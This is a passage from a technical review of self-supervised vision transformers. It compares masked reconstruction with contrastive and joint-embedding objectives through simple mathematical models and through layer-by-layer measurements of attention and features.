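| SimMIM | Pixels of the hidden patch | Backbone tokens at hidden positions | Light crops and flips | Patch |
| MAE | Pixels of the hidden patch | Decoder outputs at hidden positions | Crops help; works without any | Patch |
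| iBOT | Teacher's distributions for another crop and for hidden patches | Class token and patch tokens at hidden positions | As for DINO | Both, with less appearance detail than pixel targets |
| I-JEPA | Averaged encoder's features for hidden patches | Predictor outputs in the target blocks | No paired crops or colour changes | Patch, with less appearance detail than pixel targets |

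## What mathematical models of training predict

A loss formula shows what training rewards, but many different networks can reach a low loss, and the formula alone does not determine which one training will produce. Several groups have therefore simplified the network and the data until they could calculate the trained weights. Most of these models are linear and have no attention, so they can predict which image features the trained network retains but not how far a token attends. One model includes an attention layer and predicts which patches each position attends to.

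### One hidden unit, two features

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The number b describes the background, such as the brightness of the lawn, and has a variance of 9 across the dataset. The number c describes the class, such as the shape of the dog's ears, and has a variance of 1. The two are independent, and each has a mean of zero. The network has a single hidden unit, h = ub + vc, so it can keep only one number per image.

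A linear autoencoder has to reconstruct both b and c from h. If h contains only the background, the best guess for c is zero and the mean squared error is 1. If h contains only the class feature, the error is 9. For a mixture that points at an angle θ away from the background direction, the error is

$$E(\theta) = 10 - (9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta$$

Keeping only the background does at least as well as any mixture, and h then gives a classifier no information about the class. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same solution. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) reviews the general link between PCA and autoencoders with a linear hidden layer.

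We can also train the same hidden unit to give matching outputs for two views of an image that share c but have independent backgrounds, like photos of the same dog on two lawns. To rule out collapse, we fix the variance of h at 1, so that 9u² + v² = 1. The average squared difference between the two outputs is 18u². This is 2 if the unit keeps only the background (u = 1/3) and 0 if it keeps only the class feature (u = 0), so training keeps the class feature.

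The invariance objective succeeds here because the augmentation changed the lawn and preserved the shape of the ears. If it had done the reverse, the same objective would have trained the model to represent the lawn instead.

### Pixel variance and recognition

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, argue that real photographs resemble this example. They analysed a linear encoder V with K outputs, which feeds both a classifier W and a decoder Z:

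$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W^{\top}V^{\top}X - Y\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert Z^{\top}V^{\top}X - X\rVert_F^2$$

X holds the images and Y holds their labels. When λ = 0, the best encoder is the one for classification, and as λ grows, it approaches PCA. Balestriero and LeCun proved that the best encoder is the same for every λ only if the top K eigenspaces of XᵀX and YᵀY coincide. XᵀX measures the pixel similarity of each pair of images, and YᵀY shows which pairs share a class. Classification and reconstruction therefore have the same best encoder only if the main patterns of pixel similarity are also the main patterns of class membership.

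Real datasets never met this condition exactly, so the paper defines a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the label structure the k highest-variance directions capture. In the two-feature example, the score is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. For images without backgrounds, it was already high when k was 20% of the input dimension. For TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose only in proportion to k, and full alignment required as many hidden units as input values.

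They then tested the idea on a nonlinear classifier by projecting all TinyImageNet images onto a subset of the principal directions and training a ResNet9, a small convolutional network, on the filtered images. Test accuracy was 45% with the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%.

The experiment shows that pixel error is a poor measure of how useful a reconstruction is for classification, because a reconstruction could capture 90% of the variance and still lack much of the information that separates the classes. It doesn't show that a typical low-variance direction is more useful than a high-variance one. The two subsets overlap, since 90% and 20% add up to more than the total, and the bottom one contains far more directions because variance falls steeply from one direction to the next.

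According to the variance argument, plain reconstruction will learn broad patterns of light and colour before the finer differences that distinguish classes. A principal direction usually extends over the whole image, and much of the variance in photographs is coarse, so the argument does not imply that reconstruction favours local detail. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied 512 photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They found that patterns 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide held about 70% of the detail energy, a measure of how strongly an image varies at each scale.

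Balestriero and LeCun observed this order in several autoencoders. The top directions appeared first in the reconstructions, and the bottom ones followed exponentially more slowly. They suggest that this is why MAE's accuracy is still rising after 1,600 epochs. They also trained pairs of ResNet34 autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy could range from 50% to almost 90%. A network can evidently store class information without reconstructing images any worse, but the reconstruction loss does little to encourage this.

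### What masking changes

MAE reconstructs images from damaged inputs, so the argument about plain autoencoders does not directly apply. Balestriero and LeCun also solved the linear model for damaged inputs. They proved that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel does not change how well the features serve any supervised task. The effect of masking depends on the data. In their calculations, masking improved alignment for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, especially when the encoder had few outputs. For images of Arabic digits, where alignment was already strong, every mask they tried was harmful except one that hid single pixels.

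Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show where the benefit comes from. They studied a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit and compared what each objective rewards when the unit reads the input along a direction r:

$$\text{plain: } r^{\top}\Sigma r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\,r^{\top}(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,r$$

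Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and ρ is the fraction of inputs hidden. The diagonal of Σ, which holds each input's variance, drops out of the masked reward because a hidden input cannot be used to predict itself. Only the covariances between different inputs remain.

In a three-patch version of the earlier example, one patch contains the background feature, with variance 9, and the other two both contain the class feature, with variance 1. Plain reconstruction gives the background feature a reward of 9 and the class feature a reward of 2, so the unit keeps the background feature. Under masking, the background feature's reward is 0 because no other patch helps to predict it. The class feature's reward is ρ(1−ρ), which is positive, so the unit keeps the class feature.

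If the lawn also fills two patches, however, its masked reward is 9 and the unit keeps the lawn again. Masking removes the reward for variation confined to one place, but not the reward for large, predictable backgrounds. Photographs contain plenty of both, so this theory gives no reason to expect MAE to ignore backgrounds.

Medina Moreira and colleagues proved a stronger result for data with one shared feature and independent noise whose strength varies across inputs. Masked reconstruction finds the shared feature once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of inputs. Under certain conditions on the noise, PCA fails to find it however large that multiple is.

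Their theory also implies that, when the shared feature is weak, training with one fixed mask per image at MAE's 75% ratio needs about 2.7 times as many images as training with a new mask each time. With ten masks per image, the factor falls to about 1.2. In experiments with a ViT-B on ImageNet-100, new masks gave better linear probing results than fixed ones when the team used no random crops or flips. Adding crops and flips removed much of the difference, mainly by improving the fixed-mask models. This makes sense because a new crop puts different content under the same mask, but the team ran each ViT condition only once.

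*From Pixels to Components* (Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) applied the variance argument to the design of the mask. It hid a random set of principal components instead of patches, so that the visible and hidden parts both extend over the whole picture. With ViT-Tiny models, this gave better classification than MAE's patch masking on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and three medical datasets. All five datasets use small images, so the advantage may not persist at the scale of ImageNet.

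### When each objective keeps the right feature

In the two-feature example, the augmentation replaced the background completely. Real augmentations are less well targeted and can also damage useful features. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) works out how good the augmentation has to be for each objective. In its model, useful and irrelevant features occupy separate directions. The augmentation adds general noise, which can affect any direction, and noise that imitates the irrelevant variation, scaled by a factor α.

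The reconstruction model recovers the original image from an augmented one. The joint-embedding model gives two augmented versions similar outputs, under the constraint that its outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Van Assel and colleagues found exact solutions for both. With unlimited images, each model discards the irrelevant features if and only if α² exceeds a threshold. For a single class feature of variance s, general noise of variance t on that feature, and a background of variance g that receives no general noise, their formulas reduce to

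$$\alpha^2_{\text{reconstruction}} = \frac{g(s+t)}{s^2} - 1, \qquad \alpha^2_{\text{joint}} = \frac{t}{s}$$

The table applies them to the example, where s = 1.

| Background variance g | Noise on class feature t | Reconstruction needs | Joint embedding needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | α² > 8 | α² > 0 |
| 9 | 1 | α² > 17 | α² > 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | nothing | α² > 1 |

In the first row, any noise on the background is enough for joint embedding. Reconstruction needs background noise with a variance above 8 × 9 = 72, so that the background in the input becomes almost useless for predicting the original. Equal noise on both features would not help reconstruction, which agrees with Balestriero and LeCun's result on Gaussian noise.

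The constraint in joint embedding rescales every output to the same variance, so a large feature gains no advantage from its size and the background's variance g does not appear in the threshold. Which features joint embedding keeps depends on how much the augmentation disturbs each one relative to its variance. In the third row, the augmentation damages the class feature but not the weak background, so joint embedding keeps the background unless α is large enough. Reconstruction keeps the class feature in this case without any special augmentation, because the class feature has the larger variance. With one class feature, reconstruction has the lower threshold when g is smaller than s, and joint embedding does when g is larger.

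With enough data, a supervised linear model learns to ignore irrelevant features under any augmentation, because images with the same label have many different backgrounds. The two self-supervised models train without labels, so more data does not remove these thresholds or compensate for a poor augmentation.

Van Assel and colleagues tested the comparison by corrupting the ImageNet-100 images used for pretraining, at increasing levels of severity. They trained MAE and DINO with ViT-B/16, and BYOL, a joint-embedding method without negative examples, with a ResNet-50. From the mildest to the most severe level, linear probing accuracy fell by these amounts:

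| Corruption | MAE | DINO | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9% to 46.8% | 68.7% to 60.2% | 66.7% to 58.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6% to 44.8% | 67.6% to 59.0% | 67.2% to 56.4% |
| Zoom blur | 64.1% to 51.3% | 69.4% to 64.9% | 70.1% to 63.8% |

MAE lost far more in every case, as the theory predicts for strong irrelevant variation. But each method used its own default augmentations, and DINO's include blur and colour changes that MAE's lack. Some of DINO's advantage may therefore come from its augmentations rather than from comparing features instead of pixels.

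A second set of experiments varied the augmentation directly. The team trained ResNet-50 models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with and without a mild form of the same corruption as an augmentation. With heavy fog, the added augmentation raised the accuracy of VICReg, another joint-embedding method, from 43.5% to 70.9%. For SimCLR, a contrastive method, it helped in 67.5% of the 80 combinations of corruption type and strength. It did not help with spatter, which may be because spatter covers parts of the object, and the theory assumes that irrelevant variation leaves the useful features intact.

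### A transformer layer with one dominant feature

The linear models do not include attention between patches. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) analyses how the weights of a single attention layer with one head change during training. It calls a feature "global" if it fills the largest area of the image and "local" if it fills a small one. Unlike all the meanings of "global" described earlier, this one depends only on how many patches contain the feature.

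Each image in their data belongs to one of several clusters. A cluster divides the image into areas, and all patches in one area contain the same feature, multiplied by a factor that varies between images. No feature occurs in more than one area or cluster. For example, an image of 196 patches could have a dominant feature that fills 116 patches and ten minor features that fill 8 patches each.

The layer has one trainable matrix, Q, which determines the attention weights. Huang and colleagues separated its effect into two kinds of quantity:

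$$\Phi_{p \to v} = e_p^{\top}Q\,v, \qquad \Upsilon_{p \to q} = e_p^{\top}Q\,e_q$$

Here e_p is the position embedding of patch p. The feature–position correlation Φ measures how strongly position p attends to patches that contain the feature v, wherever they are. The position–position correlation Υ measures how strongly p attends to position q, whatever q contains. In the proof, Υ stays close to zero and the model learns almost entirely through Φ. Learning to attend to fixed positions would help little, because two positions that share an area in one cluster may not share one in another, and because position q may be hidden.

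**Masked reconstruction.** Training starts with Q = 0, so every position attends equally to all the others. Suppose half the patches are hidden, including one from a minor area. Its prediction is an average over the image, in which the dominant feature outweighs the correct one by 58 visible patches to 4. The most effective first correction is to attend less to the dominant feature. Let g be the share of attention that goes to visible patches in the dominant area, and a the share that goes to visible patches in the hidden patch's own area. Up to constant factors, the two relevant correlations change at the rates

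$$\dot\Phi_{\text{dominant}} \approx -g\,[\,g(1-g) + a(1-a)\,], \qquad \dot\Phi_{\text{own}} \approx a(1-a)^2$$

At the start, g = 58/196 and a = 4/196, which gives rates of about −0.068 and +0.020, so the main change in the first phase is that the position stops attending to the dominant feature. As g shrinks, the first rate falls below the second in magnitude, and the second phase begins. Attention to the patch's own area then grows faster as a increases, until a reaches one third and growth starts to slow. At the end, nearly all attention from the hidden position goes to visible patches in its own area.

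Patches in the dominant area need only the second phase, because the feature they depend on already receives most of the attention. If the imbalance between large and small areas is mild enough, every patch needs only the second phase. In all these cases, masked reconstruction learns both the dominant and the minor features, because each hidden patch adds its own term to the loss.

**Contrastive learning.** The contrastive version averages the layer's outputs over all patches and compares the averages for two randomly masked copies of the image. If we ignore the hidden patches and variations in feature strength, the similarity of the two copies is

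$$\sum_i \bar a_i^{\,2}$$

where ā_i is the average share of attention that area i receives. If every patch attended to its own area, the dominant area would receive 116/196 of the attention and each minor area 8/196, and the similarity would be about 0.37. If every patch attended to the same area, the similarity would be 1. The loss therefore favours attending to a single area, but it does not determine which one. The dominant area wins because it receives the most attention at the start and so has the largest gradient. Huang and colleagues proved that at the end of training almost all attention from every patch goes to the dominant area, even when the imbalance is slight.

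This result assumes that clusters share no features. The dominant feature is then enough to tell any cluster from the others, so the contrastive loss doesn't require the rest. The theorem doesn't cover data such as images of two dog breeds that appear on identical lawns and differ only in their ears. The dominant feature could not separate these breeds, so a contrastive loss would require the model to use the ears.

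The "MAE" in this analysis also differs from a real MAE. Hidden patches pass through the attention layer as blanks, and the layer itself makes the prediction, much as in SimMIM. The theorem describes where these blank positions attend. A real MAE has such positions only in its decoder, so the result applies most directly there. The theorem does not show whether the visible patches in the encoder learn the same attention pattern.

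### Tests on real networks

These models have at most one attention layer and no class token, though other researchers have modelled class-token readout separately. Most of them represent useful and irrelevant features as separate directions or separate patches, whereas in a photograph the same edge can belong to both a dog and the grass behind it. Esser and colleagues list the benefits of depth and attention in learning from unlabelled data as an open theoretical question. The models are therefore most useful for the specific predictions they make about networks too complex to solve.

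Huang and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that distant patches attend to the same region after contrastive training and to different regions after masked training. Using a measure of attention diversity, they found this pattern in the last layers of trained ViT-B models. However, they had designed the mathematical model to explain similar observations by Park and colleagues, so the agreement is only modest support. A harder test would use photographs in which a plain background fills most of the frame, such as a dog on a large lawn. Taken literally, their theorem predicts that a contrastive model will attend to the lawn rather than the dog. Checkpoints saved during training could also show whether masked training first reduces attention to the largest region and only later increases attention within each patch's own region.

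The variance argument predicts that probe accuracy keeps improving after the reconstruction error has nearly stopped falling. The evidence on this is mixed. Medina Moreira and colleagues found that longer training without masks could lower the reconstruction error while linear probe accuracy fell. Useful features may develop late in training, but a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that they will.

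Xie and Alanwar provide a test of whether predicting features is better than predicting pixels. They trained ViT-S/16 models on ImageNet-100 for 300 epochs with the same encoder, predictor and masks, and changed the target from I-JEPA's features to pixels. The optimiser settings also differed. These are the linear probing accuracies, averaged over two runs:

| Shape of the hidden region | Pixel target (%) | Feature target (%) |
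|---|---|---|
| Thin strips | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Scattered patches | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| Four blocks | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Two blocks | 59.1 | 65.3 |

Predicting features was better only when the hidden blocks were large. Van Assel and colleagues' model cannot produce this reversal, because it represents an augmentation only by the amount of noise it adds in each direction, and its constraint on the outputs rules out collapse. Xie and Alanwar argue that with scattered masks, nearby patches make I-JEPA's targets easy to guess from low-level cues. The encoder can then come to rely on those cues, and because the targets come from a running average of the encoder itself, they become even easier to guess. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the running average with a fixed, already trained network, the gap between scattered patches and blocks shrank from 19 points to 1.5.

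## Measurements of attention in trained models

A ViT-B/16 produces 144 attention tables per image, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers reduce each table to one or two numbers and compare these across layers and training methods. In the late layers, the results broadly match the prediction of Huang and colleagues that tokens attend to the same target after contrastive training but not after masked training. The training methods differ less in the early layers, and masked models keep some long-range heads at every depth.

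### Reach and agreement

Attention distance measures how far tokens reach. If A_ij is the weight that token i puts on token j, and d_ij is the distance between their patches, the attention distance of a head is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,d_{ij}$$

averaged over many images. Imagine a row of four tokens, one unit apart. If the first token puts weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the four, its distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Uniform weights of 0.25 give it a distance of (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5. On a square image, a head with uniform weights has an attention distance of about half the image's width. Such a head counts as "global" although it hasn't selected anything.

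Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures whether the attention map depends on which token is attending. Park and colleagues treat all attending tokens (queries) as equally likely and the attention weights as the probability of each attended token (key):

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}, \qquad I(q,k) = H(k) - H(k \mid q)$$

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. H(k) is the entropy of the average map, and H(k|q) is the average entropy of the individual queries' maps. If every query has the same map, the two entropies are equal and the NMI is 0, no matter which keys receive the attention. If each query attends to a single key that no other query attends to, the NMI is 1.

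| Attention pattern on four tokens | Attention distance | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Each token attends only to itself | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 attend equally to 1 and 2; tokens 3 and 4 attend equally to 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 attend equally to 3 and 4; tokens 3 and 4 attend equally to 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All tokens attend equally to 1 and 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Attention can therefore span long distances whether or not all tokens share a target, so the two numbers have to be read together.

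Some studies also measure the entropy of each query's attention map, which is low when a token attends to few others, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two heads' maps, which is zero when the maps are identical. Unlike KL divergence, normalized mutual information (NMI) compares queries within one head.

### Supervised models as a baseline

Raghu and colleagues measured attention distance over 5,000 images in supervised transformers trained on JFT-300M, a very large labelled dataset. The two lowest layers had the mixture of short-range and long-range heads described earlier, but every head in the two highest layers was global. Transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their lower layers, and the largest models were much less accurate. They concluded that using local information early is probably important for good performance, and that a transformer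 needs enough data to learn to do this.

The amount of data cannot be the only factor in whether lower layers attend locally. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) measured attention in DeiT, a supervised ViT-B trained on ImageNet with strong augmentation. Its lower layers attended locally and its higher layers more globally. DeiT's augmentation, its smaller size or both may explain the difference from Raghu and colleagues' ImageNet models, but neither study tested this.

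### Contrastive and masked models

Park and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images to compare the official MoCo v3 and SimMIM versions of ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet. The two models have the same architecture and pretraining dataset, but they differ in augmentations as well as loss.

MoCo v3 had a much higher attention distance than SimMIM, especially in the later layers, where its NMI was also much lower. In the photograph of the dog on the lawn, this means that an ear token and a grass token in a late MoCo v3 layer would both attend to nearly the same region, roughly the shape of the dog. In SimMIM, each token would attend mostly to patches that are near it or look like it. Park and colleagues call the contrastive pattern an "attention collapse into homogeneity". The network still gives different images different outputs, so this is a different problem from the collapse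 that DINO's centring and sharpening prevent.

The same study found that DINO had long-range, query-independent attention like MoCo v3, while BEiT and MAE were closer to SimMIM. Smaller versions of MoCo v3 and SimMIM, down to ViT-Tiny, showed the same contrast as the base models.

The pattern has exceptions within each model. MoCo v3's third layer attends locally, and a few of its heads have an NMI close to 1. NMI is lower in the late layers of MAE's encoder than in SimMIM, but higher in MAE's decoder. This is consistent with SimMIM's last layers acting as a decoder, since reconstructing a masked patch depends on what surrounds its position.

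Xie and colleagues, who included several of SimMIM's developers, had already compared MoCo v3 and SimMIM with supervised DeiT. In the late layers of DeiT and MoCo v3, most heads attended broadly across the image, and in the last three layers the differences between heads almost disappeared. SimMIM had both local and global heads, and both focused and broad ones, in every layer. Its average attention distance fell slightly with depth. Calling masked models "local" is therefore a simplification, because their lower average comes from having many local heads alongside the global ones.

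How local attention is also depends on the masking. Xie and colleagues varied the masking ratio and the size of the masked squares with Swin-B. Attention distance was small when the average hidden pixel was 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one, and fine-tuning also worked best in this range. Local attention may be related to the better accuracy, but the experiment cannot show that it was the cause, because changing the masking also changed the difficulty of the whole task.

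To test whether the late, uniform layers are useful, Xie and colleagues also removed between two and eight of the last layers from a supervised SwinV2-B before fine-tuning it. The smaller network was better than the full one at estimating human poses and about as good at estimating depth. Removing layers from the masked model brought no such benefit. They attribute the difference to the lack of diversity among the heads in the supervised model's late layers. Another possible explanation is that those layers are specialised for ImageNet's classes, which would make them a poor starting point for pose estimation even if their heads were diverse.

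The decoder used in training can also affect the encoder's attention. *Hybrid Distillation* (2023) trained student transformers to reproduce a teacher's features, using different decoders. With no decoder or only a linear layer, the student's attention was hardly more diverse than the teacher's, and sometimes less. With extra attention layers in the decoder, the student's attention became more diverse, but its last layer no longer captured long-range patterns. MoCo v3 and MAE differ in both objective and decoder, so some of the difference in their attention may come from the decoder.

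### Six training methods, layer by layer

Walmer and colleagues studied more training methods with the same ViT-B/16 architecture. Their supervised model was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They compared it with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and with DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT. For each model they averaged attention over 5,000 photographs, 100 from each of 50 ImageNet classes.

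All six models had many global heads in the first layers. Attention distance then fell to its lowest values around layers 3 to 6. This pattern differs from Raghu and colleagues' account, in which attention becomes more global with depth, but agrees with Park and colleagues' observation that MoCo v3's third layer is unusually local. Scarce training data can't fully explain the global heads in the first layers, because CLIP also has them and was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs.

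The models diverged after the middle layers. Walmer and colleagues measured distance from the patch tokens, and also averaged the attention maps of the class token:

| Training | Reach of heads in the last layers | Average class-token map in the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CLIP | All global | A few scattered positions, repeated across heads and layers |
| DINO, MoCo v3 | All global | A blob in the centre |
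| MAE, BEiT | A mixture of local and global | Varied, covering more of the image |

The central blobs appear because DINO and MoCo v3 heads tend to attend to the main object, which photographers usually put in the middle. The researchers attribute the varied maps of MAE and BEiT to the need to reconstruct every part of the image.

An appendix extends the comparison to 20 models, from ViT-S to ViT-H, with patches 8 to 32 pixels wide. The order of local and global layers depended mainly on the training method and changed little with model size or patch width.

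### Heads that attend to a fixed neighbour

A head that attends one patch to the left has the same average distance as a head that attends one patch up. To see such differences, Walmer and colleagues centred each patch token's attention map on that token and averaged the centred maps over the 5,000 images. Some heads attended almost entirely to the token's own position. Others attended to a soft neighbourhood around it, or to a neighbourhood stretched along a row or column.

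The most unusual type was the offset local head, which attends to a point beside the token, always in the same direction. One such head might always collect information from the patch below the token, such as the patch below a dog's ear. All six models had learned such heads, and some larger models also had diagonal ones.

Offset heads let a transformer distinguish between neighbours in different directions, as convolution does automatically. A 3-by-3 filter has a separate weight for each neighbour, so it can distinguish an eye above a nose from a nose above an eye. A head that attends equally in all directions can detect only that the two are close together. Walmer and colleagues infer that offset heads are necessary in vision transformers. Their presence in every model makes this plausible, but the team did not test it by removing the heads.

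Offset heads also give each query its own target, so their NMI should be close to 1. The few heads with such values in MoCo v3's third layer could be offset heads or heads that attend to the token's own position. Either kind conflicts with the one-layer model of Huang and colleagues, in which attention between fixed positions stays near zero throughout training. The arrangement of neighbouring parts does not matter in that model, so training does not favour learning an offset.

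### Does long reach mean global information?

A large attention distance shows only that tokens attend to distant patches. Huang and colleagues object that this can happen when each patch attends to a different distant area, without the network combining information about the image as a whole. The pattern with the largest distance in the four-token table, 2, is an example, because the two halves of the row attend to each other and share no target.

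One proposed metric measures attention diversity. For each query patch, the coordinates of the n patches with the largest attention weights form a list of 2n numbers. The metric is the average distance between these lists over all pairs of queries. A low value means that the queries attend to the same area.

In the row of four tokens, each position has one coordinate. With n = 2 and positions listed from left to right, the metric is 0 when all tokens attend to tokens 1 and 4. It is 1.41 for both patterns in which the two halves have different targets, although their attention distances are 0.5 and 2. Unlike NMI, the metric accounts for how far apart the targets are, so two queries that attend to adjacent patches count as nearly alike.

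Huang and colleagues applied the metric to all 12 heads in the last layer of four ViT-B/16 models, using 152 images and the ten largest weights per query. MAE's attention was more diverse than that of MoCo v3, DINO and supervised DeiT. This confirms the contrast Park and colleagues found with NMI, though only for the last layer.

These numbers don't measure whether a network uses what it attends to. A large attention weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is small or carries nothing useful. In the supervised and CLIP models, late heads attend over long distances, but Walmer and colleagues could find no spatial meaning in the scattered positions these heads attend to. The researchers suggest that scene analysis is complete by these layers, which prepare the final output. DINO's late heads attend equally far, but their attention follows objects, so attention distance alone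 cannot distinguish these two very different kinds of processing.

Restricting attention is a more direct test. Park and colleagues used masks to limit MoCo v3's attention to a window around each token. As the window shrank, linear probing accuracy fell and fine-tuning accuracy rose. Long-range attention evidently helps MoCo v3 produce features that a linear classifier can separate, but it does not seem to explain why the network is a good starting point for further training.

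### Attention after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a network's attention. In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared two copies of ViT-Tiny, which has only 5.7 million parameters. One was pretrained with MAE and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the other was trained from scratch on the same labels. The two had very similar attention, except that attention in the middle layers of the MAE copy was more local and concentrated on fewer tokens.

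*An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended this work and also examined a fine-tuned MoCo v3 model, whose middle layers still attended more broadly than those of the fine-tuned MAE model. Park and colleagues found a similar narrowing of the gap at ViT-B size. Fine-tuning sharply lowered SimMIM's NMI in the later layers, bringing it closer to MoCo v3's, though it generally remained higher. Supervised fine-tuning thus removes much of the difference in the last layers, where it was largest, and leaves more of it in the middle layers.

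Wang and colleagues kept only the first few pretrained blocks, gave the rest random weights, and fine-tuned the network on ImageNet. The early blocks alone provided most of the benefit of pretraining, which could explain why a network with unhelpful late layers can still fine-tune well. On smaller datasets, the later blocks mattered more.

The accuracies fit this pattern. On ImageNet, the MAE version reached 78.0% and the MoCo v3 version 76.8%, against 75.8% without pretraining. On Flowers, which has about 2,000 training images, MoCo v3 reached 94.8% and MAE 85.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that MoCo v3's broad attention lets fine-tuning take "shortcuts", in which the network relies on global features and makes too little use of local patterns that would help to separate similar classes. Park and colleagues' result with restricted windows is consistent with this. However, the two pretrained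 networks differ in much more than their attention, and nobody has shown that the shortcut causes the gap on ImageNet.

Gao and colleagues found that a ViT-Tiny with random weights had a much higher attention distance and entropy than one pretrained with MAE, so MAE training makes attention more local. The effect is stronger in small networks. In the higher layers, an MAE ViT-B attended more globally and broadly than an MAE ViT-Tiny. Walmer and colleagues may have seen so little effect of size because the 20 models they compared included no ViT-Tiny.

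### Heads that follow objects

The strongest claim for global processing in DINO is that its last layer picks out objects without labels. Walmer and colleagues tested how specific this is to DINO. They kept the patches that received the top 60% of the class token's attention and measured their overlap with human outlines of the object. In all six models, the overlap for the best head in each layer neared its peak by layers 3 to 6. MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT had heads that matched objects about as well as DINO's. In the supervised and CLIP models, the overlap dropped around the middle of the network, where the scattered attention patterns begin.

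In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) looked for object-centric heads without using the class token. For each head, they measured the similarity between every pair of patches separately for queries, keys and values, then averaged the three similarity maps. They sorted all heads into five clusters and gave the label "object-centric" to the cluster with the most heads from the final layer, where earlier work had found the clearest object maps.

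When a 12-layer DINO model processed 4,000 photographs of everyday scenes, this cluster regularly included heads from the ninth to eleventh layers and some from earlier ones. Four of the 12 heads in the final layer usually fell outside it. In a 24-layer model, the cluster's most consistent members were all in the last three layers. The cluster is therefore "distributed" in that it spans several layers, but it is still concentrated near the end of the network.

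The method defines the cluster through the final layer, so the clusters alone do not prove that the heads follow objects. Rawlekar and colleagues therefore used the selected heads to locate objects in unlabelled photographs. They counted a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with a labelled object's box was above 50%. On the VOC 2007 dataset, an existing method that uses all final-layer heads of DINOv3 was correct for 26.0% of images. Using only the selected final-layer heads raised this to 27.5%, and adding the selected heads from other layers raised it to 30.8%.

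An MAE ViT-B/16 also had object-centric heads in many layers. Its similarity maps separated objects from backgrounds, but with blurrier borders and more stray background patches than DINO's. Rawlekar and colleagues reported object-location scores only for DINOv2 and DINOv3, so it is unclear how well MAE's noisier maps would locate objects.

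## Measurements of features, layer by layer

Attention weights show where a token collects information, but not what it contains afterwards. To learn that, researchers compare the feature vectors of tokens within one image, the average vectors of different images, or the outputs of two networks for the same images. The results for MAE are the most puzzling. Its loss applies to individual patches, yet its patch tokens fail several tests of patch-level content. They also contain much more information about the class of an image than MAE's linear probing score suggests.

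### Moving tokens together or apart

If all the tokens of an image use the same attention weights, the attention step adds the same vector to each of them. The late layers of MoCo v3 come close to this. In SimMIM, attention depends more on which token is attending, so the tokens can move in different directions.

Suppose each image has two tokens, and each token is a single number. The table shows each of the two kinds of movement separately.

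| | Image A | Image B | Distance between tokens of one image | Distance between image averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All tokens of an image move together | −3, −2 | 3.5, 4.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Tokens of an image move apart | −3, 4 | −2.5, 4.5 | 7 | 0.5 |

Park and colleagues found the first kind of movement in MoCo v3 and the second in SimMIM. They measured both with singular value decomposition. If the rows z_i of a matrix are the 196 patch tokens of one image, the decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions v_k and a singular value σ_k for each:

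$$\sigma_k^2 = \sum_i (z_i \cdot v_k)^2$$

A large σ_k means the tokens extend far along direction k. If the values fall slowly from largest to smallest, the tokens occupy many directions. The same calculation works for a set of images, with each image's average token as a row.

Most of MoCo v3's layers barely increased the spread of tokens within an image, and some reduced it, but they greatly increased the spread of the image averages. SimMIM's layers did the reverse, except that the last few brought the tokens of an image closer together again. Park and colleagues also plotted the tokens of single images before and after attention. Those plots compare different layers, MoCo v3's last and SimMIM's first, but the singular values cover every layer and show the same contrast.

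The uniform shift may also limit how much a contrastive model gains from size. In the later layers of MoCo v3, different heads produced similar outputs, and going from ViT-S to ViT-B, which has more heads, hardly changed this. In SimMIM, the extra heads made the outputs more diverse. The additional layers of a contrastive ViT-L mostly left the features unchanged.

### Frequencies on the token grid

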